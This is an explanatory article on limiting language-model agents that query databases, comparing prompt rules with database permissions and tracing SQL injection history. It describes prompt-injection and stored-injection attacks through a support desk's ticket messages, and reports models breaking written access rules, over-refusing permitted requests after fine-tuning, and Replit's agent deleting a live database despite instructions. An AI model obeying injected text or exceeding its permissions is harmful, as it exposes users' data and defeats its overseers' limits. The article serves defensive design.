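# Database permissions and prompt rules as limits on language model agents

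## How does a language model agent query a database, and what limits it?

Most organizations keep their records in relational databases, which store data in tables with rows and named columns. Programs read and change those tables with commands in SQL, the standard database language. For decades, people who could not write SQL needed an analyst to answer their questions or a programmer to build a screen for looking up the answers. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, removed much of that dependence because they can turn a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL.

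An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a database and reading what they return before it acts again. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent for its own business data, which works across 70,000 datasets. Thousands of employees use it every day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*.

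Databases have long had ways to restrict the programs that connect to them. These controls date from a time when programmers wrote most queries in advance and could take responsibility for them. An agent writes its queries as it runs, sometimes just after reading text from an untrusted source. Developers can limit it by telling the model in its prompt what not to do, or by setting database permissions that block forbidden queries.

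### A support desk

A small invented company will serve as the example throughout. Its support desk keeps four tables.

| Table | What one row holds |
|---|---|
| `customers` | A customer's number, name and email address |
| `tickets` | A request for help: its number, the customer it belongs to, a subject and a status |
| `ticket_messages` | One message within a ticket, in the words of whoever wrote it |
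| `integration_tokens` | A secret key with which the desk's software logs in to an outside service, such as a payment processor |

Tickets 101 and 102 belong to customer 1, and ticket 103 belongs to customer 2. The same agent answers questions for customers and staff. Staff may see every ticket, but customers may see only their own. Nobody who asks the agent a question has any reason to see a token.

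### One question, one query

Customer 1 logs in and asks which of their tickets are still open. The application first assembles the prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives. It contains the developer's instructions, a note that the person asking is customer 1, the schema (a list of the tables and their columns) and the question. From this the model produces a query:

```sql
SELECT id, subject FROM tickets
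WHERE customer_id = 1 AND status = 'open';
```

The model's query is only text until ordinary program code sends it to the database, over a connection the code has opened with its own login. The database parses the statement, checks whether that login may read `tickets`, and if so, runs it. If it returns one row, such as ticket 102 about a late refund, the code turns the row back into text and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes a sentence telling the customer that ticket 102 is open.

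Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the translation step as a search for the most probable query:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $S$ is the schema and $\hat{Q}$ is the query the system selects. The formula has no symbol for the person asking, which is reasonable for a definition of translation but matters for security. A request to show ticket 103 yields the same SQL whoever types it. That query is correct when customer 2 or staff ask but leaks data when customer 1 asks, and nobody can tell these cases apart from the query alone.

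### From one query to a loop

A system that sends only one query per question cannot recover from a bad query. Suppose the desk's `status` column contains "pending" where the model guessed "open". The query runs without error but returns nothing, and the system wrongly tells customer 1 that they have no open tickets.

An agent can query a database as many times as it needs. *SQL*, a guide from the makers of LangChain, a widely used library for building on language models, names this as the main difference between an agent and a fixed chain. In the guide's outline, the agent picks the tables that seem relevant, fetches their schemas, writes a query, has a model check it for common mistakes and runs it. If the database reports an error, the agent corrects the query and runs it again. *MARS-SQL* (2025), a paper on a training system of the same name, records a model that typed `fprm` for a table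 named `frpm`, read the database's error message, fixed the name and got its data. OpenAI's agent also reacts to results that look wrong even when the database reports no error. Xu and colleagues write that when a query returns zero rows, the agent investigates its join or filter and tries again.

*Learning to Retrieve* (2026) puts the loop into notation. At turn $t$ the agent acts on a state

$$s_t = (x, h_{t-1}, b_t),$$

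where $x$ is the original request, $b_t$ is the number of steps it has left, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history: every earlier action paired with what came back. Whatever the database returns at one turn therefore becomes part of what shapes every later query. If a row contains a customer's message, that message is now in the history too.

These loops can be long. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required combining data from two separate databases. They ran every task twice and labelled each step by hand. Runs averaged 12.67 SQL queries, of which about seven explored the databases by listing tables or sampling columns and only 1.26 attempted the complete query. The tasks were harder than most support desk questions, and o3 is no longer a recent model, so the exact count will not carry over. Agents will probably still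 explore, since an agent that does not know a database has to learn what it contains. A support desk agent that samples each table could pull `integration_tokens` into its prompt even without an attack.

### The connector

Each application used to have its own code for connecting the model to the database. Much of this code now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools to an AI application, and Model Context Protocol's *Server concepts* lists database servers among the common kinds. The application gets the list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

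The model's freedom depends on the tool. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes a sample tool named `execute_sql` with a parameter described as the SQL query to execute. A tool like that lets the model send any query it can write. The support desk could instead offer a tool that accepts only a ticket number and passes it to a parameterized query, whose structure a programmer fixed beforehand.

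Under the specification, applications should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A "permission denied" error from the database can reach the model the same way, and the agent may well respond by trying a different query. This can be harmless or even useful. When a user lacks access to a table, OpenAI's agent either reports this or, as Xu and colleagues explain, falls back on other datasets that the user is allowed to read. But it means that a limit on an agent has to hold against repeated, varied attempts, most of them made in good faith.

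The Model Context Protocol requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but doesn't define "proper". It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but that person will probably stop reading the queries when a single answer takes a dozen of them.

### Where a limit can sit

The easiest limit to add is a prompt rule, an instruction in the model's input about what it may or may not query. LangChain published one in an example prompt for SQL agents: "DO NOT make any DML statements". DML, or data manipulation language, is the part of SQL that changes rows, and the rule goes on to list `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. A case study by the AI company Cohere contains the same sentence. `DROP`, which removes a whole table, is not strictly a DML statement, but a capable model will almost certainly understand what the author meant, which is part of the appeal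 of prompt rules. They can also express anything a person can put into words, including conditions that no database has a setting for, such as not discussing a refund until a manager has replied. However, they depend entirely on how the model interprets them, because a rule changes which queries the model is likely to write but has no effect on a query once it is written.

A permission works at the other end, after the writing is over. The terms used here are those of PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, though other systems have close equivalents. A role, as PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* defines it, is a database identity that can stand for a user or a group of users. A new table starts out closed: according to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, normally only its owner or a superuser, an administrator with unlimited rights, can do anything with it. Everyone else needs a grant, a command that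 gives a role a particular privilege on a particular object. If the support desk's agent connects under a role named `support_agent`, one such command is:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO support_agent;
```

The role can now read `tickets` but cannot change it. If nobody has granted the role anything on `integration_tokens`, directly or through a group, then a query on that table fails, whether the model misunderstood the question, was exploring, or was manipulated by an attacker. The database does not receive the prompt, so nothing in the prompt can affect the permission check. This protection requires an ordinary role, because superusers can access every object regardless of grants, according to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*.

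The database receives a role and a statement but none of the conversation, which is also a drawback when users share a login. Many applications, including the support desk, connect through a service account, a single login for all their users. Customer 1, customer 2 and a member of staff all reach the database as `support_agent`. A grant that lets staff read ticket 103 therefore lets customer 1's session read it too, unless the database also applies row-level security, policies that decide which rows each user can read or change. Access through OpenAI's data agent is instead "strictly pass-through", in the words of Xu and colleagues, so each employee can query only the tables they could already read without the agent.

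The usual principle for deciding what the shared role may do is least privilege, which means giving a program only the privileges its task needs. For text-to-SQL systems, Dave and colleagues translate this into read-only roles. LangChain tells developers to scope the connection's permissions as narrowly as possible, and adds that this will "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risks. Least privilege is difficult to apply to an agent because its task is whatever the next person asks, whereas a conventional program does a fixed set of things and its programmer can list the tables it touches. The support desk's role has to cover every legitimate question from customers and staff, which requires far more access than any one question needs. Leaving out `integration_tokens` is easy, but it is harder to decide what `support_agent` may do with `ticket_messages`.

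### Two entrances for untrusted text

Text from outsiders reaches the agent through questions and stored data. On a public support desk, anybody with an account can ask a question. Customers also write the contents of `ticket_messages`, which the agent reads when a staff member asks for a summary of the week's complaints.

Either kind of text can carry a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows data as if it were an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, relays an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): an applicant hides a sentence in a CV, and the system that screens applications follows it as an instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which input meant as data runs as part of a database query, but the NCSC considers the resemblance misleading. Developers can train models to favour real instructions, or mark the data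 as data, but according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, these measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The model receives the request $x$ and the returned rows as one run of text, even though the notation of the loop gives them separate symbols.

How an attack reaches the agent affects whose access it can exploit. If customer 2 types a hostile question, the agent handles it in customer 2's own session, which a well-designed system can restrict to customer 2's data. If customer 2 instead leaves a hostile message in ticket 103, it does nothing until somebody else's question leads the agent to read it. That person may be a staff member, for whom the agent can rightly read every ticket. This second attack is called a stored injection. The term can also cover notes that agents or their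 users saved earlier, since agents read those too. Users of OpenAI's agent can save corrections to a memory, and Xu and colleagues mention that some of these memories are global.

### Three harms

The most obvious harm is disclosure, such as customer 1 learning what is in ticket 103 or anyone obtaining a token. An agent whose role can write could also make unauthorized changes, such as deleting tickets or replacing the email address on a customer's account. LangChain warns of both dangers in a security note for a connector to a different kind of database. It recommends narrowly scoped credentials, with read-only users as a good way to prevent changes and deletions.

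Discussions of access pay less attention to false answers, partly because these can occur without an attacker. A query can run successfully and still return a wrong result. Xu and colleagues mention badly matched joins and unhandled missing values, errors that "can silently invalidate results". The best systems now avoid most such errors. Dave and colleagues cite ReViSQL, a system from March 2026 that reached 93.2% accuracy on an expert-checked portion of the BIRD benchmark, slightly above the reference score for human experts. That still leaves about one question in fifteen with a wrong result, and the person who asked usually can't tell which answers are wrong.

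An attacker can also make the agent give a false answer. If customer 2 writes in ticket 103 that a manager has already approved a refund, the agent may repeat this to a staff member as fact. Database grants don't prevent this, because the agent has read only rows that its role is allowed to read and has changed nothing.

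## How was SQL injection brought under control, and does the cure carry over?

A support ticket that misleads an agent into running the wrong query resembles SQL injection, a well-known attack. Since the 1990s, attackers have typed text into web forms and got databases to execute part of it as SQL. SQL injection has a complete technical fix, but whether that fix can also protect an agent depends on how the fix works.

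### How input became commands

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, rain.forest.puppy (1998) explained that websites built queries by pasting a visitor's text into a half-written line of SQL. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in a row, so a visitor could add one to the page's own command. The visitor needed no database password because the page had already logged in, and the extra command could "go wherever the normal pages/SQL can go". A colleague had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

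Security researchers call a program in that position a confused deputy. It has more authority than the person making the request, who gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

Suppose the support desk has a page where staff look up a customer by name, and its programmer wrote:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

For a customer called Lee this works. For a customer called O'Brien it produces:

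```sql
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text starts and ends. Given the name O'Brien, the database therefore takes `'O'` as the whole name, reads `Brien` as the next part of the command, and stops with a syntax error. Part of a customer's name has become part of the program without any attack. *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications* (Anley, 2002) starts from the same kind of stray apostrophe and considers what happens if the leftover text is valid SQL. On the paper's sample login page, an attacker could delete the table of users or log in as another user without a password. The page connected to the database as `sa`, SQL Server's administrator account, so the injected commands had almost no limits.

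Real break-ins followed. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) describes getting into a security website through the SQL of its forum software. According to the Pwnie Awards, the security community's prizes for its best and worst moments, a later surge of automated attacks reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

### Why cleaning the input kept failing

The natural remedy is escaping, or rewriting special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. Inside quoted SQL text, two consecutive apostrophes stand for one, so a program can turn `O'Brien` into `O''Brien` before pasting it in. Escaping repairs the lookup page, but it was already failing elsewhere in 1998. As rain.forest.puppy noted, one of Microsoft's page formats doubled every apostrophe automatically. This didn't protect number fields, because numbers appear in SQL without quotes,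 so a hostile value there didn't need an apostrophe.

Escaping can also fail when other code changes the text afterwards. Anley describes an application that escapes a name correctly and then cuts it to a maximum length. The cut can remove the second apostrophe of a pair and undo the protection.

Other programmers used blocklists, which reject input containing certain words or symbols. Anley's sample list includes `select`, `update`, `delete` and `drop`, which are also ordinary English words. A support desk using the list would reject a message asking to update an address. The list would still miss some attacks, because attackers kept finding new techniques and a later cleaning step could turn harmless-looking text into a forbidden word.

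Even a database's own developers can get escaping wrong. In February 2025 PostgreSQL fixed four of its escaping functions. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) says they failed to handle quoting characters correctly in text with an invalid encoding. An attacker could exploit this when an application passed the escaped text to psql, PostgreSQL's command-line tool. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "incorrect assumption" that escaped input cannot cause an injection. Rapid7, the security company that found the flaw, had been studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote support software. In every scenario it tested, a successful attack also needed the PostgreSQL flaw. The BeyondTrust attacks had compromised machines at the US Treasury Department, according to SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Flags New PostgreSQL Zero-Day Connected to BeyondTrust Exploitation*.

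### Fixing the structure first

A parameterized query never mixes the value with the command. The programmer writes a placeholder where the value will go:

```sql
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = $1;
```

PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its communication protocol describes two ways to send a query. In the simple protocol, which the faulty lookup page uses, a program sends one string, and the server parses and immediately executes it. In the extended protocol, the server first parses the text with the placeholder still in it and works out which table to read and what to compare. The result is a prepared statement. The program then supplies the values, and the server binds them to the placeholders and executes the query. The server has already parsed the query by the time it binds `O'Brien`, so it just compares those seven characters with the names in the table.

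The difference is easy to write down. Let $a$ and $b$ be the fixed text on either side of a value $v$. Pasting gives the query a structure

$$T_v = \mathrm{parse}(a \,\|\, v \,\|\, b),$$

where $\|$ means joining text end to end. The structure depends on $v$, so whoever chooses $v$ has some say in what the query does. With a parameterized query $q$, the server computes

$$T = \mathrm{parse}(q), \qquad \text{result} = \mathrm{run}(T, v).$$

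Here $v$ does not affect the parsing, so $T$ is the same for every possible value. Escaping replaces $v$ with a cleaned version but still passes it to the parser, so it has to be correct for every string, query position and character encoding. PostgreSQL's escaping functions missed a case despite years of use.

PostgreSQL's library function for parameterized queries also accepts only one command per call, which the documentation describes as an extra defense against injection. That limit alone would block the 1998 attacks that added commands to a query. The *Phrack* article had already recommended passing parameters to queries stored in the database as the best protection.

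However, placeholders can stand only for values, not for the names of tables or columns, according to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers. OWASP recommends taking those names from the program's own code and considers letting users choose them a symptom of poor design. Anley thought that an attacker with any influence over the non-data parts of a query could probably control the database.

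A fixed query structure doesn't make a value authorized, either. Suppose the desk's website fetches tickets with a parameterized query, and customer 1 changes the number in the request from 101 to 103. Unless something else checks who is asking, the database returns customer 2's ticket. OWASP also warns about this case, which involves no SQL injection.

### Harm from text already in the database

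In what Anley calls second-order SQL injection, the hostile text takes effect only when the application reuses it after storing it. In Anley's example, an attacker registers with a username that contains an apostrophe. The registration page escapes the apostrophe, and the database stores the name as the attacker typed it. When the attacker later asks to change their password, the password page reads the username from the database and pastes it into a new query without escaping it, because the name comes from the application's own records. The apostrophe ends the name early, and the query changes the administrator's password instead of the attacker's.

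Escaping protects only one query. The text is stored unescaped, so every later query that uses it needs protection again. Anley considered this problem "present in most large applications" that relied on escaping. Hostile text could also bypass the web form, for example by entering through an email interface or an error log. Binding the username in the second query would have prevented the attack, since binding works the same way wherever a value comes from.

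Stored injection against an agent works similarly, with a message sitting in `ticket_messages` until a later reader acts on it. But the password page could work without interpreting the username, and the agent has to interpret the message to do its job.

### The second line of defense

OWASP ranks parameterized queries first among its primary defenses. Safely built stored procedures, which are queries kept inside the database, come second, followed by checking input against a list of allowed values. OWASP puts escaping last and labels it "strongly discouraged". It lists least privilege as an additional defense, to limit the damage when an injection succeeds. In one of its examples, a site's login page uses a database account with read-only access to the table of usernames and passwords, while the sign-up page uses a separate account that can add rows.

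This order makes sense for a conventional program, because parameterization stops the attack and privileges only matter if a programmer forgot to parameterize a query.

Using stored procedures to prevent injection could conflict with limiting an application's database permissions. OWASP describes SQL Server installations where administrators could give an application only one of three standard roles, and only the database owner's role could run stored procedures. A website that used them therefore needed a login with full control of the database, which gave an attacker who broke in some other way far more access than before.

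### An unfinished victory

In the NCSC's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. A decade of leaks led to better defaults, and David C now considers the flaw rare on websites.

SQL injection still does a great deal of damage in other software. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p stole data through SQL injection flaws in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The attacks affected 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security company Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

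The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded in March 2024 with a joint alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*. They noted that the open-source database MySQL had offered prepared statements since 2004 and that others had called SQL injection flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. They asked software makers to have their development tools enforce parameterized queries. This addresses the main weakness of prepared statements, which, according to TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements*, is that programmers have to remember to use them every time.

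MITRE's latest ranking of software flaws, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. The ranking is based on how common and severe each weakness was across 39,080 vulnerability records. It does not necessarily contradict David C's account, because the records cover all kinds of published software, including obscure products, and a reported flaw has not necessarily been exploited. MITRE links only four SQL injection flaws to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 20 for operating system command injection.

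The old mistake also turns up in modern code. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for software developers, who manage them through a web dashboard called Studio. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found two SQL injection flaws in Studio by reading its source code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE · supabase/supabase* describes one of them, in which a page pasted a value from its own web address into a query. Neighbouring code used escaping functions, but this page did not. If a logged-in developer opened an attacker's link, the attacker's SQL would run against that developer's database, with permission to change it. The browser also saved the value, so the attack could repeat on later visits.

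The code behind the other flaw did call an escaping function, but Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase* explains that the function returned any value that looked like an array unchanged. An attacker could therefore write a link that ran SQL with the dashboard's elevated database role.

Supabase had patched both flaws by 3 May 2026, a day before Anthropic sent in its reports. The patched code still relies on escaping, which keeps its weaknesses, but it assigns a special data type to SQL built from fixed text and escaped values. A programmer who passes an ordinary string where the code expects that type should get an error before the program runs, so escaping no longer depends on programmers remembering to do it.

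Models now seem to find flaws faster than people repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

### Where the comparison with prompt injection breaks down

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that the two will have similar cures. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterization enforces this distinction, which the engine already makes. A language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token, or small piece of text, from all the text so far.

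David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix the web pages open to SQL injection in 1998 by binding the visitor's text as a parameter, but with a model they can only make confusion less likely and limit the harm it does. Where the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests not using a model.

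The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a model can never be safe because it predicts tokens. Such a model can still learn to treat a quoted message as a quotation, and training can make it much better at this. But a low failure rate is a different kind of protection from a structure $T$ that does not depend on $v$. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work, and nobody can test every message in advance.

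Better training would also leave a conflict between isolating data and letting an agent act on it. On the lookup page, the name O'Brien should affect only a comparison, but an agent's data should affect what it does next. When a message mentions the same fault as ticket 101, a good agent handling a staff request will go and read ticket 101. If developers isolated returned rows from the model as strictly as binding isolates a value, they would stop the attacks but also much of the useful work.

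### The second line becomes the first

Suppose a hostile message in ticket 103 leads the agent to query `integration_tokens` while it is helping a staff member. The query is valid SQL with no stray apostrophe and no command hidden inside a value, so neither escaping nor binding has anything to correct. If $M$ is the model and $s_t$ its state at turn $t$, which includes all the rows it has read so far, the database computes

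$$T_t = \mathrm{parse}(M(s_t)).$$

The hostile text affects $M$ before the parser starts. Making the model write its queries with placeholders doesn't change this, because the model still chooses the tables and columns, which OWASP wants to come from the program's own code. Limiting each call to one command doesn't help much either, since an agent in a loop can make another call.

Binding values is still worthwhile. A model can write a query with a placeholder and let the connector bind `O'Brien` to it, which prevents conventional SQL injection through a customer's name. If the agent can use only queries that a programmer wrote in advance, it also can't change their structure, although a misled agent could still request the wrong ticket.

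For an agent that writes its own SQL, least privilege has to be the main defense, because the permission check does not depend on the prompt. David C recommends building on such deterministic safeguards and planning for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. With a tool like `execute_sql`, the worst case is customer 2 typing SQL under the role `support_agent`. OWASP's login page has a restricted account in case a programmer makes a mistake, but the agent's role has to be restricted even if no programmer does, because the agent normally chooses its own queries.

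David C also relays a stricter rule from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. On the support desk, the agent would lose access to everyone else's tickets as soon as it opened a message from customer 2. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from summarizing a week of complaints. After reading messages from both customers, it could see only the tickets that both are allowed to see, and there are none.

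Monitoring is harder for agents than for websites. David C advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts, but agents also produce many failed queries during normal exploration. Hiding error messages is also harder with agents. Anley showed that detailed database errors let an attacker map a website's tables and read any value the site's account could access, so it made sense for websites to hide them. But an agent relies on the same messages to correct its queries.

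### What still carries over

Developers can still learn from how earlier defenses against SQL injection failed. David C warns against blocking known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Blocklists failed even against SQL, which has a small fixed grammar, so they have little chance of working against ordinary language. Second-order injection is a reason to distrust text even from the organization's own tables.

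A limit also has to be enforced where a user or attacker cannot get around it. Supabase intended Studio to switch off its AI features for projects that hold sensitive health data. Only the code in the browser enforced this, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY · supabase/supabase*, so a user could bypass it by sending a request straight to the server. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* describes a related flaw, in which the server checked whether one organization had agreed to share data with the AI features and then opened a project that could belong to another. Access rules in ordinary code can be wrong too, but a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it for every future request.

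Having the right technique was not enough to end SQL injection. Advice from 1998 already included using parameters, but attackers were still exploiting the flaw to steal data on a huge scale in 2023. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the pattern, as developers build models into most applications before designing for the risk. A better default for database agents would be a connector that starts with no access and requires the developer to grant access to each table, unlike the sample web pages that logged in as `sa`.

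## How well do models obey access rules written in the prompt?

Prompt rules are easy to write, but they work only if the model follows them. If models almost always did, a support desk could reasonably give its agent a broad database role and set the detailed limits in the prompt. Researchers have tested whether models obey such rules, both when users ask ordinary questions and when attackers try to make the model break them.

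### Ordinary questions

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds access rules to three public test sets, Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. The sets contain 3,160 questions about 53 databases, and each question has a reference query that gives the right answer. The original tests let a model read everything, so Fei and colleagues had a language model invent plausible roles for each database, such as a sales analyst, and decide which columns each role could read or change. Human experts approved or corrected every set of roles. Pairing each question with the roles for its database produced 21,502 cases.

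The reference query determines whether the model should answer. Let $\Pi_r$ be the permissions of role $r$, each allowing one operation on one column, and let $\mathrm{Perm}(Q^*)$ be the permissions that the reference query $Q^*$ needs. The model should answer if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Q^*) \subseteq \Pi_r$$

and refuse otherwise. A program can work this out by parsing $Q^*$ and looking up its columns. The model has to reach the same decision from the question, the schema and a written version of $\Pi_r$. It gets one attempt and cannot run anything.

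A model commits a violation if it writes a query when it should have refused, or if it answers a permitted question with a query that needs a permission the role lacks. The violation rate is the share of all cases with a violation.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
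| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1% | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The last four are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most did far worse than the leading commercial models. The exception is DeepSeek's reasoning version, which had the lowest rate of all on Spider. Snowflake's small model, built for text-to-SQL, almost never refused a request. It also reasons before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's result. In one case, the Snowflake model correctly worked out that a request required changing records, which its role did not allow, but then wrote a query that only read them.

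Models had more trouble following the rules on larger databases. LiveSQLBench has nearly five times as many columns as Spider, and its rules are correspondingly longer. Violations also became more common as queries had to combine more tables.

These rates understate how often a model answers requests it should refuse. About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so GPT-5's violations in 10.5% of all cases could amount to 16% of the forbidden requests. But people at work mostly ask for things they are allowed to see, so a real deployment would probably have fewer violations per question than the test.

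Many of the violations would also leak nothing. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, committed about 194 violations on BIRD's 1,534 questions, but it tried to use a real column that was off limits in only 69 of them. In nearly all the others, it used only permitted columns to answer a question that could not be answered with them. A database with matching column permissions would block the 69 queries and run the rest, most of which would return a wrong answer. So even when permissions protect the restricted data, it still matters whether the model recognizes that it should refuse.

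### Hiding the forbidden columns

Leaving forbidden columns out of the schema that the model receives does not reliably prevent violations. Fei and colleagues tested this on BIRD with five models. Violation rates fell a little for the four weaker models, with DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's dropping from 49.9% to 40.1%, but GPT-5-mini's more than doubled, from 12.7% to 26.8%.

Most of that increase came from answers pieced together from permitted columns. If the support desk's agent could not see that `customers` has an `email` column, it might answer a request for contact details with a list of names, because it would not know that the email addresses exist and are off limits. GPT-5-mini also guessed the names of real hidden columns in 144 cases, whereas it had used those columns in 69 cases when they were visible. Hiding column names is a poor substitute for withholding permission, because the names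 are often easy to guess.

### Rules about rows

The support desk's main rule, that customers may see only their own tickets, restricts rows rather than columns. Fei and colleagues tested row rules only in a small trial, with 298 cases from five Spider databases. GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%, about as good as their results on columns. However, they refused permitted requests in 9.2% and 9.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% and 3.0% in the main Spider test. DeepSeek V3.2 Coder violated the rules in half the cases but refused almost no permitted requests.

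The trial was too small to support many general conclusions about row rules. It does show why a model shouldn't be judged by its violation rate alone, since a model that refused every request would never break a rule.

Fine-tuning can make a model break access rules less often but refuse more permitted requests. Fei and colleagues further trained two open models on examples of questions, roles and correct decisions from Spider. The violation rate of one, Llama-3-SQLCoder-8B, fell from 50.4% to 5.6% on new Spider questions, but its refusal rate for permitted requests rose from zero to 20.4%. On BIRD, which it had not been trained on, the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 38% to 17%. It had apparently learned to refuse more readily without learning to apply rules to an unfamiliar database. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped one model slightly and made another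 worse.

### Newer models and longer sessions

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models write much better SQL and probably follow rules better, but published tests of access rules have lagged behind them.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) tests rules that depend on how a query uses a column. For example, a query might be allowed to use a salary column to calculate an average but not to list what each person earns. With these rules in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote forbidden queries for 20.4% of the questions in the paper's version of Spider and 17.8% in its version of BIRD. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Fei and colleagues, because the rules are more subtle. But developers choose prompt rules partly because they can be subtle, so newer models' better obedience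 may help less than expected if the rules also become more demanding.

Models can also follow access rules more easily when answering a single question from a fresh prompt than under an agent's usual working conditions. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes how, during a long session, query results and history can push the rules out of the limited text a model can read at once, and the agent then stops enforcing them.

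The agent may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test in which general organizational rules in the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. The experimenters had withheld the specific facts that would have shown the agent when a rule applied, so the remaining violations were not simple disobedience. On the support desk, a model can't apply a rule against showing one customer's tickets to another if it has a ticket number but no information about whose ticket it is. That information is in the database, where `tickets` records the customer.

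Even if an agent rarely breaks the rules in its prompt, it can do serious damage when its login allows it to change data. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to leave it alone.

### A second model as a checker

A developer can have another model check each query instead of relying on the model that writes it to follow the access rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on its own versions of Spider and BIRD, with four roles per database. In the simple setup, one model received the question and the rules and either wrote a query or refused. In the two-step setup, one model wrote the query without seeing any rules, and a second model then decided whether to allow it, given the query, the user's identity and the rules.

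They scored refusals in two ways. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were justified. The usual combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. On Spider, adding a checker raised GPT-4o-mini's $F_1$ from 0.80 to 0.88. The gain came from recall, which rose from 71% to 86%, so one forbidden request in seven still got through. On BIRD recall reached 95%, but more than a fifth of the refusals were mistakes.

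Checking seems easier than deciding in advance because the checker can compare a specific query's tables and columns with the rules. Checking still became less reliable as the rules grew longer, with the two-step system's $F_1$ on BIRD falling from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones.

Miyamoto and colleagues later tested the two-step method on the Spider data that Klisura and colleagues had released. When the same model wrote and checked each query, they found forbidden queries in 0.5% to 28.8% of cases, depending on the model. They suggest that a model checking its own query tends to miss violations that it also missed when writing the query.

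There is little reason to use a model to check rules about tables and columns, because an ordinary program can do it. Klisura and colleagues used such a program to produce the correct decisions against which they marked their models. It compares the permissions a query requires with those the role has. A similar program can check the queries a model writes, and the database does this anyway if the developer sets the grants. Using a model as the checker makes more sense for a rule that an ordinary program can't test, such as whether a query suits the stated purpose.

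Some newer systems split access decisions between fixed rules and a model. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) includes a task in which fixed rules decide as many column-access questions as possible and a model handles the rest. Sending fewer questions to the model counts as an improvement in the task's scoring.

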